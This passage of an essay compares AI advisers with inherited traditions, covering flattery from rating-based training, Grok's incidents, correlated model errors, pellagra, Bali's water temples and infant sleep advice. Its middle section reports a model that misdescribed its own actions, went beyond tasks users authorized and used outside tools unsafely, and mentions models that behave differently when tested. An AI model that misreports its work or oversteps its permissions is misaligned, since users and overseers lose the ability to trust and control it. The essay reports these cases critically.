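Training on human ratings can also reward flattery, because people tend to rate an answer higher when they agree with it. Suppose 100 people ask the same question, 70 already believe the right answer and 30 a wrong one, and each approves only of answers that match their own view. A system that always gives the right answer gets 70 approvals, while one that agrees with everybody gets 100. Training on these ratings would favour the second system, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering.

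Instructions can have a similar effect. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers an update of 7 July 2025 that was live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok's developer blamed instructions to match the tone of the post being answered, keep replies engaging and not fear offending the politically correct. It said these instructions had led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech.

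The developer Willison, who follows Grok closely on his weblog, relays Ian Bicking's doubt about this explanation. Bicking argued that a change of prompt can't push other companies' models that far. If he is right, xAI's looser training was also a cause.

An assistant can also agree with the user in subtler ways. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their political identity in conversations about abortion and pressed the assistant for its view. The audit then added a question on gun control, which had not come up. Only Grok's answers on guns matched the political identity the user had revealed when discussing abortion.

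The audit also compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both when first asked about abortion and when first pressed. The newer release was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers also differed significantly. A single AI model judged the answers in this comparison, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The mirroring need not come from training on approval, because a model that has learned to predict text may continue a conversation in the direction the user has set.

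Unlike the biases of chiefs and elders, flattery favours no single party. Each user hears something close to what they already thought, so two friends who share a mistake will find that their answers agree. They would learn more by comparing answers with someone who disagrees with them.

### Aims that nobody intended

Training rewards behaviour that scores well, but different aims can produce the same score. A system rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to do what the user wants, or it may learn to finish them by any means or to report success convincingly. Developers can't tell from the score which of these it has learned.

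OpenAI encountered a problem of this sort in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarizes the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and it sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

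The same model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. Training the model to push through obstacles may also have taught it to treat the user's limits as obstacles, but this is a guess, and OpenAI has yet to identify the root cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate, keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training that rewards the correct behaviour. That training may work, but it could also teach a model to avoid only the kinds of misreporting that testers catch.

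The tests do not show that Astra had a hidden plan. A system can misreport its work without one, because its training rewarded tidy summaries. That failure would still be serious in an oracle, because a user who can't judge an answer directly may rely on the system's account of how it reached the answer, such as which sources it read and which calculations it ran.

In a milder example from July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. For a question on the conflict in the Middle East, Willison recorded a search limited to Musk's account and the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it should look for what xAI or Musk had said because xAI had built it. The company then added an instruction for Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

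If this account is correct, nobody told Grok to defer to Musk, but the effect on users was much the same as if somebody had. This is why it can be hard to infer the source of a bias from the answers alone.

### Why users rarely notice

People noticed most of these problems because they were conspicuous. Grok talked about South Africa to someone who had asked about baseball, and it displayed its searches for Musk's posts. A company skilled at influencing opinion would slant only the relevant answers, and only slightly, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy ones.

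Suppose a user asks an AI adviser which of five equally suitable pension funds to choose. A neutral adviser would name each fund 20% of the time, but this one has a 30% chance of naming the fund that pays its maker. The user sees one recommendation, with sensible reasons. If it is the paying fund, the likelihood ratio in favour of bias is only 0.30 / 0.20, or 1.5, which would raise a 10% suspicion of bias to about 14%.

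An auditor who can ask the question 400 times may detect a bias that no single user could detect. A neutral adviser would name the fund about 80 times, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 16 either way. The biased adviser would name it about 120 times.

The auditor in this example knew that the five funds were equally good. When a question is beyond everyone's understanding, nobody knows what a neutral adviser would answer, but auditors can still look for differences that should not exist. They don't need to know the right gun policy to see that an answer about guns should not depend on what the user thinks about abortion. They could also check whether a product appears in answers more often after its maker starts to advertise. Such comparisons can't reveal a bias that affects every answer equally.

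An AI system's accuracy on questions users can check is weak evidence that it is unbiased on questions they can't. It can be right about recipes, train times and arithmetic and still slant its advice on pensions, and its good record makes people more willing to believe that advice. This pattern can arise without any intent to deceive, because ordinary training corrects the errors people notice and leaves the others in place. Some models also behave differently when tested, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence.

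### What a well-meaning designer can do

So far, the comparison favours tradition, or at least traditions that no powerful group controlled. But a designer has advantages over blind selection. How much those advantages matter today depends on what companies do and what anyone can make them do.

A designer can foresee harm and prevent it, whereas selection removes a dangerous practice only after it has hurt people, and sometimes not even then, as konzo and kuru show. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used it. No process of cultural evolution could have done that. This counts in the designer's favour, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A company under more financial pressure might have set a lower standard.

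A designer can also aim at the user's welfare, whereas selection favours whatever spreads. AI companies' promises about advertising are attempts to do this. In November 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, Benji Shomair, ranked the company's priorities as user trust first, user value second and value to advertisers third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He said that OpenAI refuses some of its partners' requests. Companies also compete on such promises. Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials, and daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February.

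Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* is sceptical of OpenAI's pledge because platforms have broken similar promises. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, and an outside app later harvested data on up to 87 million people. *Digiday* expects the pledge to be tested most when OpenAI's $2.5 billion revenue target gets harder to reach.

AI companies can also publish the rules they give their systems, which is an advantage over most customs, whose original purpose nobody can look up. xAI began to publish Grok's prompts after the May 2025 incident. But two months later, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the "MechaHitler" episode was missing from the published history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator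 System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish the prompts for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek let others run their models with custom prompts, but did not disclose the prompts used in their own services. Even a complete prompt would not reveal biases that come from training.

Outsiders can also audit an AI system much more easily than a custom. They can ask the system the same question thousands of times, while Henrich and Henrich could not find enough women who ignored the Fijian taboos to make a comparison. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for detecting ideological bias that an operator has added to a prompt. In one trial, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to give it a conservative Christian slant. Their results suggest that the method also works on long prompts used in real products, although they tested only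 one such altered prompt. Audits like this one and the studies of Grok are voluntary, and a company can replace the model soon after an audit ends.

Finally, a company can be liable for harm, whereas among the Malagasy nobody could bring a case against the head of a household even when he was wrong. Courts are now considering several claims against AI companies. Techdirt's Mike Masnick reported in July 2026 that people were suing xAI over sexualized images Grok had made of them without their consent. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and has asked a court to require outside safety checks on its new models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

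Liability works best for harms like those images, where a victim can point to what the system produced. Someone who retires poor after thirty years of slightly slanted advice would have to show that the advice was biased, that they followed it and that a neutral adviser would have said something else. Few people keep the records needed to show all this.

### What to ask a provider

A user who can't inspect an AI system's reasoning can still ask who benefits from an answer and what would reveal a bias. A statement of principles helps, but the evidence in the right-hand column would be more convincing.

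| Question for the provider | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who can change the system's instructions, and who would know? | A public log that updates automatically, with a way for outsiders to confirm that it matches the prompt in use |
| Who gains if people follow this advice? | A list of payments, partnerships and the provider's own competing products, including paid results from outside tools |
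| Do advertisers do better in the answers? | An independent comparison of recommendations before and after companies start or stop advertising |
| Does the answer depend on who is asking? | The same questions from users with different stated views, repeated for every release |
| What unintended behaviour did testing find? | Results from before release, including failures, their suspected causes and the findings of outsiders who repeated the tests |
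| Who pays if the advice does harm? | Contract terms that accept liability, and stored records of the advice and of the model version that gave it |

Customers can answer some of these questions without waiting for the provider. A group of users, a consumer organization or a public agency can ask a chatbot the same question many times under different identities and publish the results.

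## Checking whether a practice fits the place it is taken to

An impartial adviser can still give people advice that suits somewhere else, and so can a tradition. If a practice has lasted for centuries in one valley, that is evidence that it works with the soil, diseases and diet there. It is evidence that the practice would work in a second valley only if the two are alike in the respects that matter, and people who follow a practice without understanding why it works don't know which respects those are.

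Conditions can also change around a practice that stays in place. Glowacki (2020), in *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, gives the example of revenge. A strong duty to avenge the dead can deter unprovoked attacks, but if unrestrained, it can lead to spiralling violence that threatens the society.

### Maize without lime

People in Mexico and Central America have lived mainly on maize for thousands of years. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes how they traditionally prepare it. Cooks boil the kernels in water with lime (calcium hydroxide) or wood ash and leave them to steep, usually overnight. They then drain and wash the kernels and grind them into dough for tortillas.

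Cooks can see that the lime softens the kernels and loosens their skins, but they can't see its effect on niacin (vitamin B3). Much of the niacin in maize is chemically bound in a form the body can't use, and the lime releases it. In feeding experiments, rats could use only about a third of the niacin in ordinarily cooked maize but all of it after cooking with lime, which implies that the lime freed about two-thirds of the total. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* reports that Žilić and colleagues found that alkali freed between 8% and 65%. People who get too little niacin, and too little of the amino acid the body makes it from, develop pellagra, which inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill if untreated.

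Spanish sailors brought maize home from the Antilles around 1530, and farmers in Spain were growing it widely by the second half of the century, according to *Pellagra—originally described in the Austrian Empire 250 years ago*. The sailors did not bring back the lime treatment. Perhaps people who already had good mills saw no use for a step that seemed only to soften the grain. The earliest description of pellagra, by the Spanish physician Gaspar Casal, dates from 1763, and the disease later appeared in Italy, France and Romania.

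Pellagra later became an epidemic in the American South. By 1915, Joseph Goldberger had shown through experiments on patients that the cause was something missing from maize-based diets, not a poison in the maize. Chemists needed two more decades to identify the missing vitamin, as *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* recounts. In the meantime, deaths peaked in 1928 at roughly 7,000 Southerners a year, according to *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (2019).

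In an earlier version of that paper, Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017) tested whether cotton had contributed to pellagra by displacing local food crops. Pellagra fell after the boll weevil, a beetle that ruins cotton, reached an area, which is consistent with farmers then growing more food. So maize prepared without lime mainly harmed people who ate little else, much as poorly processed cassava does most harm to people who eat little protein. But the comparison with the crop's place of origin is less confounded for maize than for cassava, because Mexican and Central American peasants were generally free of pellagra even though they were as poor as European peasants and ate as little meat.

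The same mismatch recurred in Africa. In *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, a doctor who worked in southwest Tanzania in the late 1970s recalls that he and his colleagues cured every case of pellagra within days, with a vitamin injection that cost pennies. But the same patients usually came back a year later, at the end of the dry season, when their households had only stored maize left.

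Vitamins can replace the niacin that lime would have released, but lime may also protect against aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. Researchers surveyed households in Guatemala's highlands and recreated their various methods in a laboratory. Every method reduced aflatoxin, though some worked better than others, according to ASU News' *Ancient cooking technique offers modern defense against dangerous food toxin* (2026). Someone who knew only about the niacin and replaced the lime with enriched flour would unknowingly lose this protection.

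### Rice and the water temples of Bali

Maize spread without the method that went with it, but in Bali outside advice displaced a method that farmers were already using. Balinese rice farmers belong to *subaks*, associations that share irrigation water, and groups of subaks coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. In the 1970s, the Indonesian government promoted new, fast-growing varieties of rice and urged farmers to plant them as often as they could, regardless of the temple schedule. Water shortages followed, along with outbreaks of pests such as the brown planthopper.

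The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer offered an explanation in *American Anthropologist* in 1993. When neighbouring subaks harvest together and then leave their fields without rice, the pests have nothing to eat. The larger the area that does this, the harder it is for the pests to find another field. Continuous planting on separate schedules gives them food all year. But subaks that plant together also need water at the same time, and the rivers can't supply everybody at once, so farmers have to plant in groups large enough to starve the pests and small enough to share the water.

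Lansing and Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers. Each simulated subak started with a random schedule, and every year it copied the schedule of whichever close neighbour had the best harvest. Within about a decade of simulated time, the subaks had formed groups that planted together, and these resembled the real temple networks. The model shows that payoff-biased copying could have produced a good schedule for the whole region without anyone understanding it, but not that the temples' schedule actually arose this way, since kings and colonial officials were also involved in Balinese irrigation.

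Later tests gave mixed support. Marco Janssen reanalysed the model in 2007 and found that its success depended on assumptions about how pests behave and how farmers decide. In 2017, Lansing and colleagues compared a newer model with overhead images of Bali's terraces. The patches that farmers had planted together varied in size as the model predicted.

The new rice may have done very well on a trial plot, where neighbouring fields were not a concern. The advice to plant continuously assumed that a field's harvest depends only on what its owner does. In Bali it also depends on what happens in the next valley, and the temple schedule accounted for that, even if no single farmer could have explained how.

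### When everyone has the same adviser

The Indonesian programme applied one rule to a whole island. A popular AI model can likewise repeat the same mistaken assumption wherever people use it. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop variety, which one disease can destroy.

Suppose each of 100 towns has its own adviser, with a 5% chance of making a ruinous mistake, and an AI model would reduce this chance to 3%. Each town has a good reason to switch, and the average number of ruined towns falls from five to three. But if the model makes the same mistake for every town, there is a 3% chance that all 100 are ruined together. With separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that 20 or more are ruined is less than one in a million. For survivability, the risk of many towns being ruined together matters more than the average,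 because neighbours can help a ruined town recover only if they are still standing.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an adviser can do harm even when there is no disaster. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best person left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's next choice, even if the ranking is badly wrong. A recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently and might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated. Each firm can still do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both then use it, and on average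 they hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

Two conditions are sufficient for this result. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. A firm that hires second must also be better off when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have the harmful effect, though not necessarily every one. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, sharing it can be best for everyone, and under one standard model of ranking errors (Plackett–Luce) the effect disappears. The effect can also be small. In one of their examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

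Kleinberg (a different one), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since proved a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. Firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total if, roughly, the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If advice can violate this assumption without limit, the loss has no limit either. The assumption is most doubtful when advice has moved to a new place, because an adviser that learned mainly from one region may be wrong more often than right about another on the points where the two differ.

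Hiring is also a competition for the same few people. Two villages can both remove the cyanide from their cassava without getting in each other's way, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's result doesn't apply to recipes. It may apply to investments, jobs or irrigation water. In Bali, planting at the same time both helped and hurt farmers. If an oracle told every subak to plant on the same day, the farmers would control the pests but run out of water.

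### How similar different models are

People who use different AI models avoid monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies.

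More recent models show a similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had AI models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A group of *n* judges with an average correlation *r* is equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4.

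The overlap is not confined to one kind of task:

- On rough numerical estimates, the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models would be worth fewer than two independent ones, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).
- On 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems, four models gave the same wrong answer 172 times, as *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports. Four models with unrelated errors would do this only if each were wrong nearly half the time.
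- On 568 forecasting questions, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 among three older models. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event catches every forecaster out, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found at least one exception. It scored models on 62 tasks, and the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, was only 0.12, while most of the others correlated at 0.90. Whether a second model adds anything may therefore depend on which two models are used and on the kind of question.

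Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. After ChatGPT appeared, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved closer to those the models would have produced, but this was explained by the forecasts becoming more accurate. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to defer to them.

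The evidence is weaker for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers converge, partly because many pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing quite different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same request. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, however, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and many people might also have chosen a river.

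### Henrich on sameness and exact copying

Henrich, whose theory supplies much of the case for trusting traditions, spoke about AI in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Patel described a future in which billions of AIs share everything they know at once. Henrich replied that wars, pandemics and bad weather constantly disturb human societies, which brings in new information. He said he would "worry about a system that is too homogeneous" and has too little noise.

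Patel then imagined copying an excellent company a thousand times, with AIs as its staff, and having the copies work on every engineering problem. Henrich found this interesting but worried about copying too exactly, because what works depends on its historical context. A company fixed in its best form might fail ten years later, after everything around it had changed. He thought keeping many different versions could solve this. He had also pointed out that many innovations began when somebody made a mistake in copying something and got a better result.

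Henrich was talking about AIs that invent things, not AIs that give advice, and he said he had no strong opinions on the subject. But both worries apply to an oracle. Accurate copying lets improvements accumulate, but it also preserves the parts of a practice that don't fit a new setting. If everyone has the same copy, people can't compare it with what a neighbour does differently.

### What local data can add

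Defenders of AI advice can reasonably reply that a recipe can't adjust itself to a new village, whereas an AI adviser can take in soil tests, satellite images or a patient's blood results before it answers. No tradition ever had such information. One model can therefore give different answers in different places, and European maize-eaters could have asked it what their diet lacked. Lansing and Kremer's work also supports this reply, since they needed a computer model and local measurements to show what the temple schedule was doing.

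Farming is a promising example. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. In an earlier trial of forecasts made without AI, in the state of Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found that farmers adjusted how much land they planted to match the forecast. Such forecasts are specific to a place, and farmers learn within weeks whether the rain came. But a flaw in one forecasting system could mislead millions of people in the same season.

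A case from medicine shows why local data may not be enough. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a system that used each patient's record to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the system at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a score of 0.63. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

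The system had plenty of data about each Michigan patient, but it interpreted the data using rules learned from patients elsewhere, and nobody can tell from an individual prediction whether those rules still hold. Epic later released a new version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients first. A chatbot has the further problem that it usually knows only what the user thinks to mention. A family that had never heard of niacin would have had little reason to mention that it ate little besides maize.

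### Testing the fit

Someone who receives advice from elsewhere can start by checking what it assumes. Users can ask an AI adviser to list the conditions under which its answer would be wrong. The list may omit the condition that matters, but users can check each one it includes. They can also change a local detail and ask again. If the adviser recommends the same maize recipe to a family that eats almost only maize and to one that also eats meat and vegetables, it isn't using the difference in their diets.

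The next step is to find out how the new place differs from the old one, and people who know the new place can do this better than subject experts. They can say what else families eat, where the water comes from and what has failed before. They should also ask what would happen if all their neighbours took the same advice, since an adviser answering one farmer at a time may never consider it.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice if the advice doesn't fit. In Michigan, researchers noticed by comparing the system's alerts with what happened to the patients. The doctors in Tanzania recognized pellagra at once, but they were in a hospital far from the kitchens where it began. Balinese farmers could see the pests in their own fields. They also remembered the old schedule, and because the temples that had run it were still there, many went back to it.

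## Comparing how fast advice spreads with how fast harm shows

Balinese farmers saw the pests while people still remembered the old planting schedule, so they could return to it. Some harms take much longer to appear, and more people may take up a practice in the meantime. The harm from bad advice therefore depends on how fast it spreads as well as how bad it is.

### The exposure rule

*Harm latency* is the time between following bad advice and being able to see that it did harm. If a practice spreads at a steady rate, this gives a rough estimate of how many people take it up before anybody can see the harm:

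share exposed ≈ speed of spread × harm latency

Suppose a harmful custom spreads to another 1% of villages each year and its harm shows after five years. By the time the first village can see the harm, about 5% of villages have the custom, and the other 95% can still refuse it. A custom that spreads by imitation may start slowly and then speed up. If it begins in 1% of villages and doubles its reach every year, it will be in 32% of them after five years.

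An AI company can change a widely used assistant for all its users within a day or two, so unless any harm shows within hours, the change reaches everyone first. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), or about one in seven people alive. Over the past year, users have increasingly asked it about health and finance, an OpenAI product lead said in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Mistakes on those subjects can take years to show. Both the user figure and the account of what people ask come from OpenAI.

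If one user in 1,000 asks a particular question each week and the assistant answers it badly, that makes 1.2 million bad answers a week. The table compares this assistant with the village custom that spreads by 1% a year.

| Time until the harm shows | Villages that have the custom | Bad answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Under 0.01% | 0.5 million |
| 1 year | 1% | 62 million |
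| 5 years | 5% | 312 million |
| 30 years | 30% | 1.9 billion |

Some of these answers go to the same people, and many people ignore advice, so the last column counts opportunities for harm rather than injuries. Because everybody gets the new advice in the same week, there are few people without it to compare them with.

### Advice to lay babies on their fronts

Long before AI, advice could spread faster than people noticed its harm. In the middle of the 20th century, childcare experts began telling parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. This position greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the death of a baby under one that remains unexplained after investigation. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and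 2002 and compared it with the medical evidence of the time.

Until the mid-1950s, nearly all the books favoured putting babies to sleep on their back or side. In 1944, a New York State pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although babies didn't usually sleep that way. Health officials began a campaign against front sleeping. A year later, a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and reported that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty, and the campaign soon ended.

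Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby on his back was more likely to choke if he vomited, and might flatten one side of his head by always turning it the same way. Many other authors repeated these arguments. They were plausible, but nobody had tested whether babies were safer on their fronts. A few authors disagreed, including one who in 1966 called front sleeping an American fashion and warned of suffocation.

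The advice spread over decades. Gilbert and colleagues collected studies that recorded how healthy babies slept, for comparison with babies who had died. The share of healthy babies who slept on their fronts was 11% in London around 1960, 4% in Northern Ireland in the mid-1960s, 25% in several parts of the United Kingdom in the late 1970s and 58% in the Avon area of England in the late 1980s. These figures are only a rough guide because the places differ, but they suggest a rise of about two percentage points a year.

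Evidence of harm appeared fairly early in this rise. By 1970, researchers had published two studies that compared babies who died with healthy ones. Gilbert and colleagues combined the two and found that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those on their backs. The 95% confidence interval was 1.15 to 7.47, so the true effect could have been small or very large, but chance was unlikely to explain the result.

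Nobody combined the studies at the time. Froggatt, who ran the second, doubted his result because it held for the position babies usually slept in but not for the position their parents found them in. Bergman, an American researcher, reported that 85% of SIDS victims in a large study were on their fronts and claimed, without figures, that this was normal for the community. Several teams collected data on sleeping position in the 1970s and early 1980s, but none published their findings until 1986 or later. The books stopped recommending the front after 1988, and the British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991.

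Doctors in 1970 may not have had enough evidence to justify new advice. They had only two studies, with a wide margin of error, and the combined evidence that sleeping on the front was riskier than all other positions was not statistically significant until 1986. Gilbert and colleagues answer that a proper review in 1970 should at least have led people to publish more studies sooner. If so, researchers might have settled the question when perhaps a tenth of British babies slept on their fronts, instead of more than half.

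SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries once the campaigns began. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the estimate for England and Wales crude. They assume that without the advice, the rate would have stayed at 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign, and they attribute every death above that rate to the advice. The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that in some countries deaths had begun to fall before the campaigns. According to *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, later studies put the odds of SIDS for babies sleeping on their fronts at between 2.3 and 13.1 times those for babies on their backs, so the danger itself is well established.

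Harm latency has to include the time people need to trace the harm to its cause. Babies who died of SIDS usually died within months, but it took about thirty years to trace the danger to sleeping on their fronts. Most babies who slept that way survived, and neither a parent nor a family doctor could tell from one death what had caused it, so only a count of many babies could reveal the danger.

The harm was also harder to see because parents who followed the advice tended to have babies at lower risk anyway. Suppose that sleeping on the front triples a baby's risk, but that families who follow childcare books have only a third of the usual risk because they are better off. If only these families lay their babies on the front, their babies die at the same rate as everybody else's, and a simple comparison shows no harm. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. It would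 explain why the measured odds ratio was 2.95 when experts favoured or tolerated front sleeping, and 6.91 after they turned against it. Bereaved parents may also have misreported whether they used the position that experts condemned at the time. If prosperous, healthy people are the first to follow an AI system's medical advice, their good health could hide its mistakes in the same way.

Many parents changed their habits quickly once they heard the warning. In Avon, the share of healthy babies sleeping on their fronts fell from 58% to 28% after local publicity, and a study of three English regions in 1993–95 found only 3%. But *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that Finnish clinics still frequently recommended side sleeping in the early 2000s, despite new guidelines. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and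 colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that a fifth of American mothers don't lay their young babies on their backs.

### Five days in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering spread and ended far more quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI begins to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: the release is complete.
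- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly. Late that night it edits the system prompt, which removes much of the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on Tuesday, Sam Altman said free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

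The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company now thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

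OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing the new model. Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the model. Expert staff also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off. No test measured flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the quantitative results and later called this the wrong decision.

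The trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting that they were too likeable. The experts' unease was better evidence, but it was hard to quantify, and OpenAI gave it less weight. The company has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when they are hard to measure.

Still, OpenAI could undo its change quickly, an advantage that no tradition had. The Fore had no central command that could restore their earlier funeral customs, and toxic elixirs poisoned people in China for centuries. A harmful custom has thousands of followers, each of whom has to learn that it is harmful and decide to stop. One company can change an AI assistant's advice for everybody, which makes a bad change dangerous but also lets the company reverse it for everybody at once.

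### Harms that a quick reversal can't prevent

A company can reverse a change only after somebody notices the harm. Suppose a harm takes thirty years to show and people then take five years to give up the practice. If a company could withdraw the advice in a day, people would be exposed for thirty years instead of thirty-five, which is only about a seventh less.

People noticed the flattery within days because they could see it in the replies. But someone who reads an answer about pensions or diet can't tell from it what will happen decades later. The advice to lay babies on their fronts would probably have passed OpenAI's 2025 checks. Babies sleep longer on their fronts, so parents who tried it might well have given it a thumbs-up. A small trial wouldn't have revealed the deaths either. Even at two deaths per 1,000 babies a year, only about 0.4 deaths would be expected in a week in a trial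 with 10,000 babies.

A fast correction also helps little when people can't undo what they did. Someone who resigned or stopped taking a vital medicine on the Saturday of the GPT-4o episode would have gained little from the old model's return on Tuesday. OpenAI's two posts don't estimate how many people acted on bad advice during those days. AI agents that carry out tasks themselves could make this worse, because they leave people less time for second thoughts. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm each payment.

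Some harms also damage people's ability to recover. If a region gives up an old method of farming and the people who knew it die, withdrawing the new advice won't bring the method back. The hardest combination to survive is advice that everyone follows, harm that takes a generation to show, and a previous practice that nobody remembers.

### When old knowledge goes out of date

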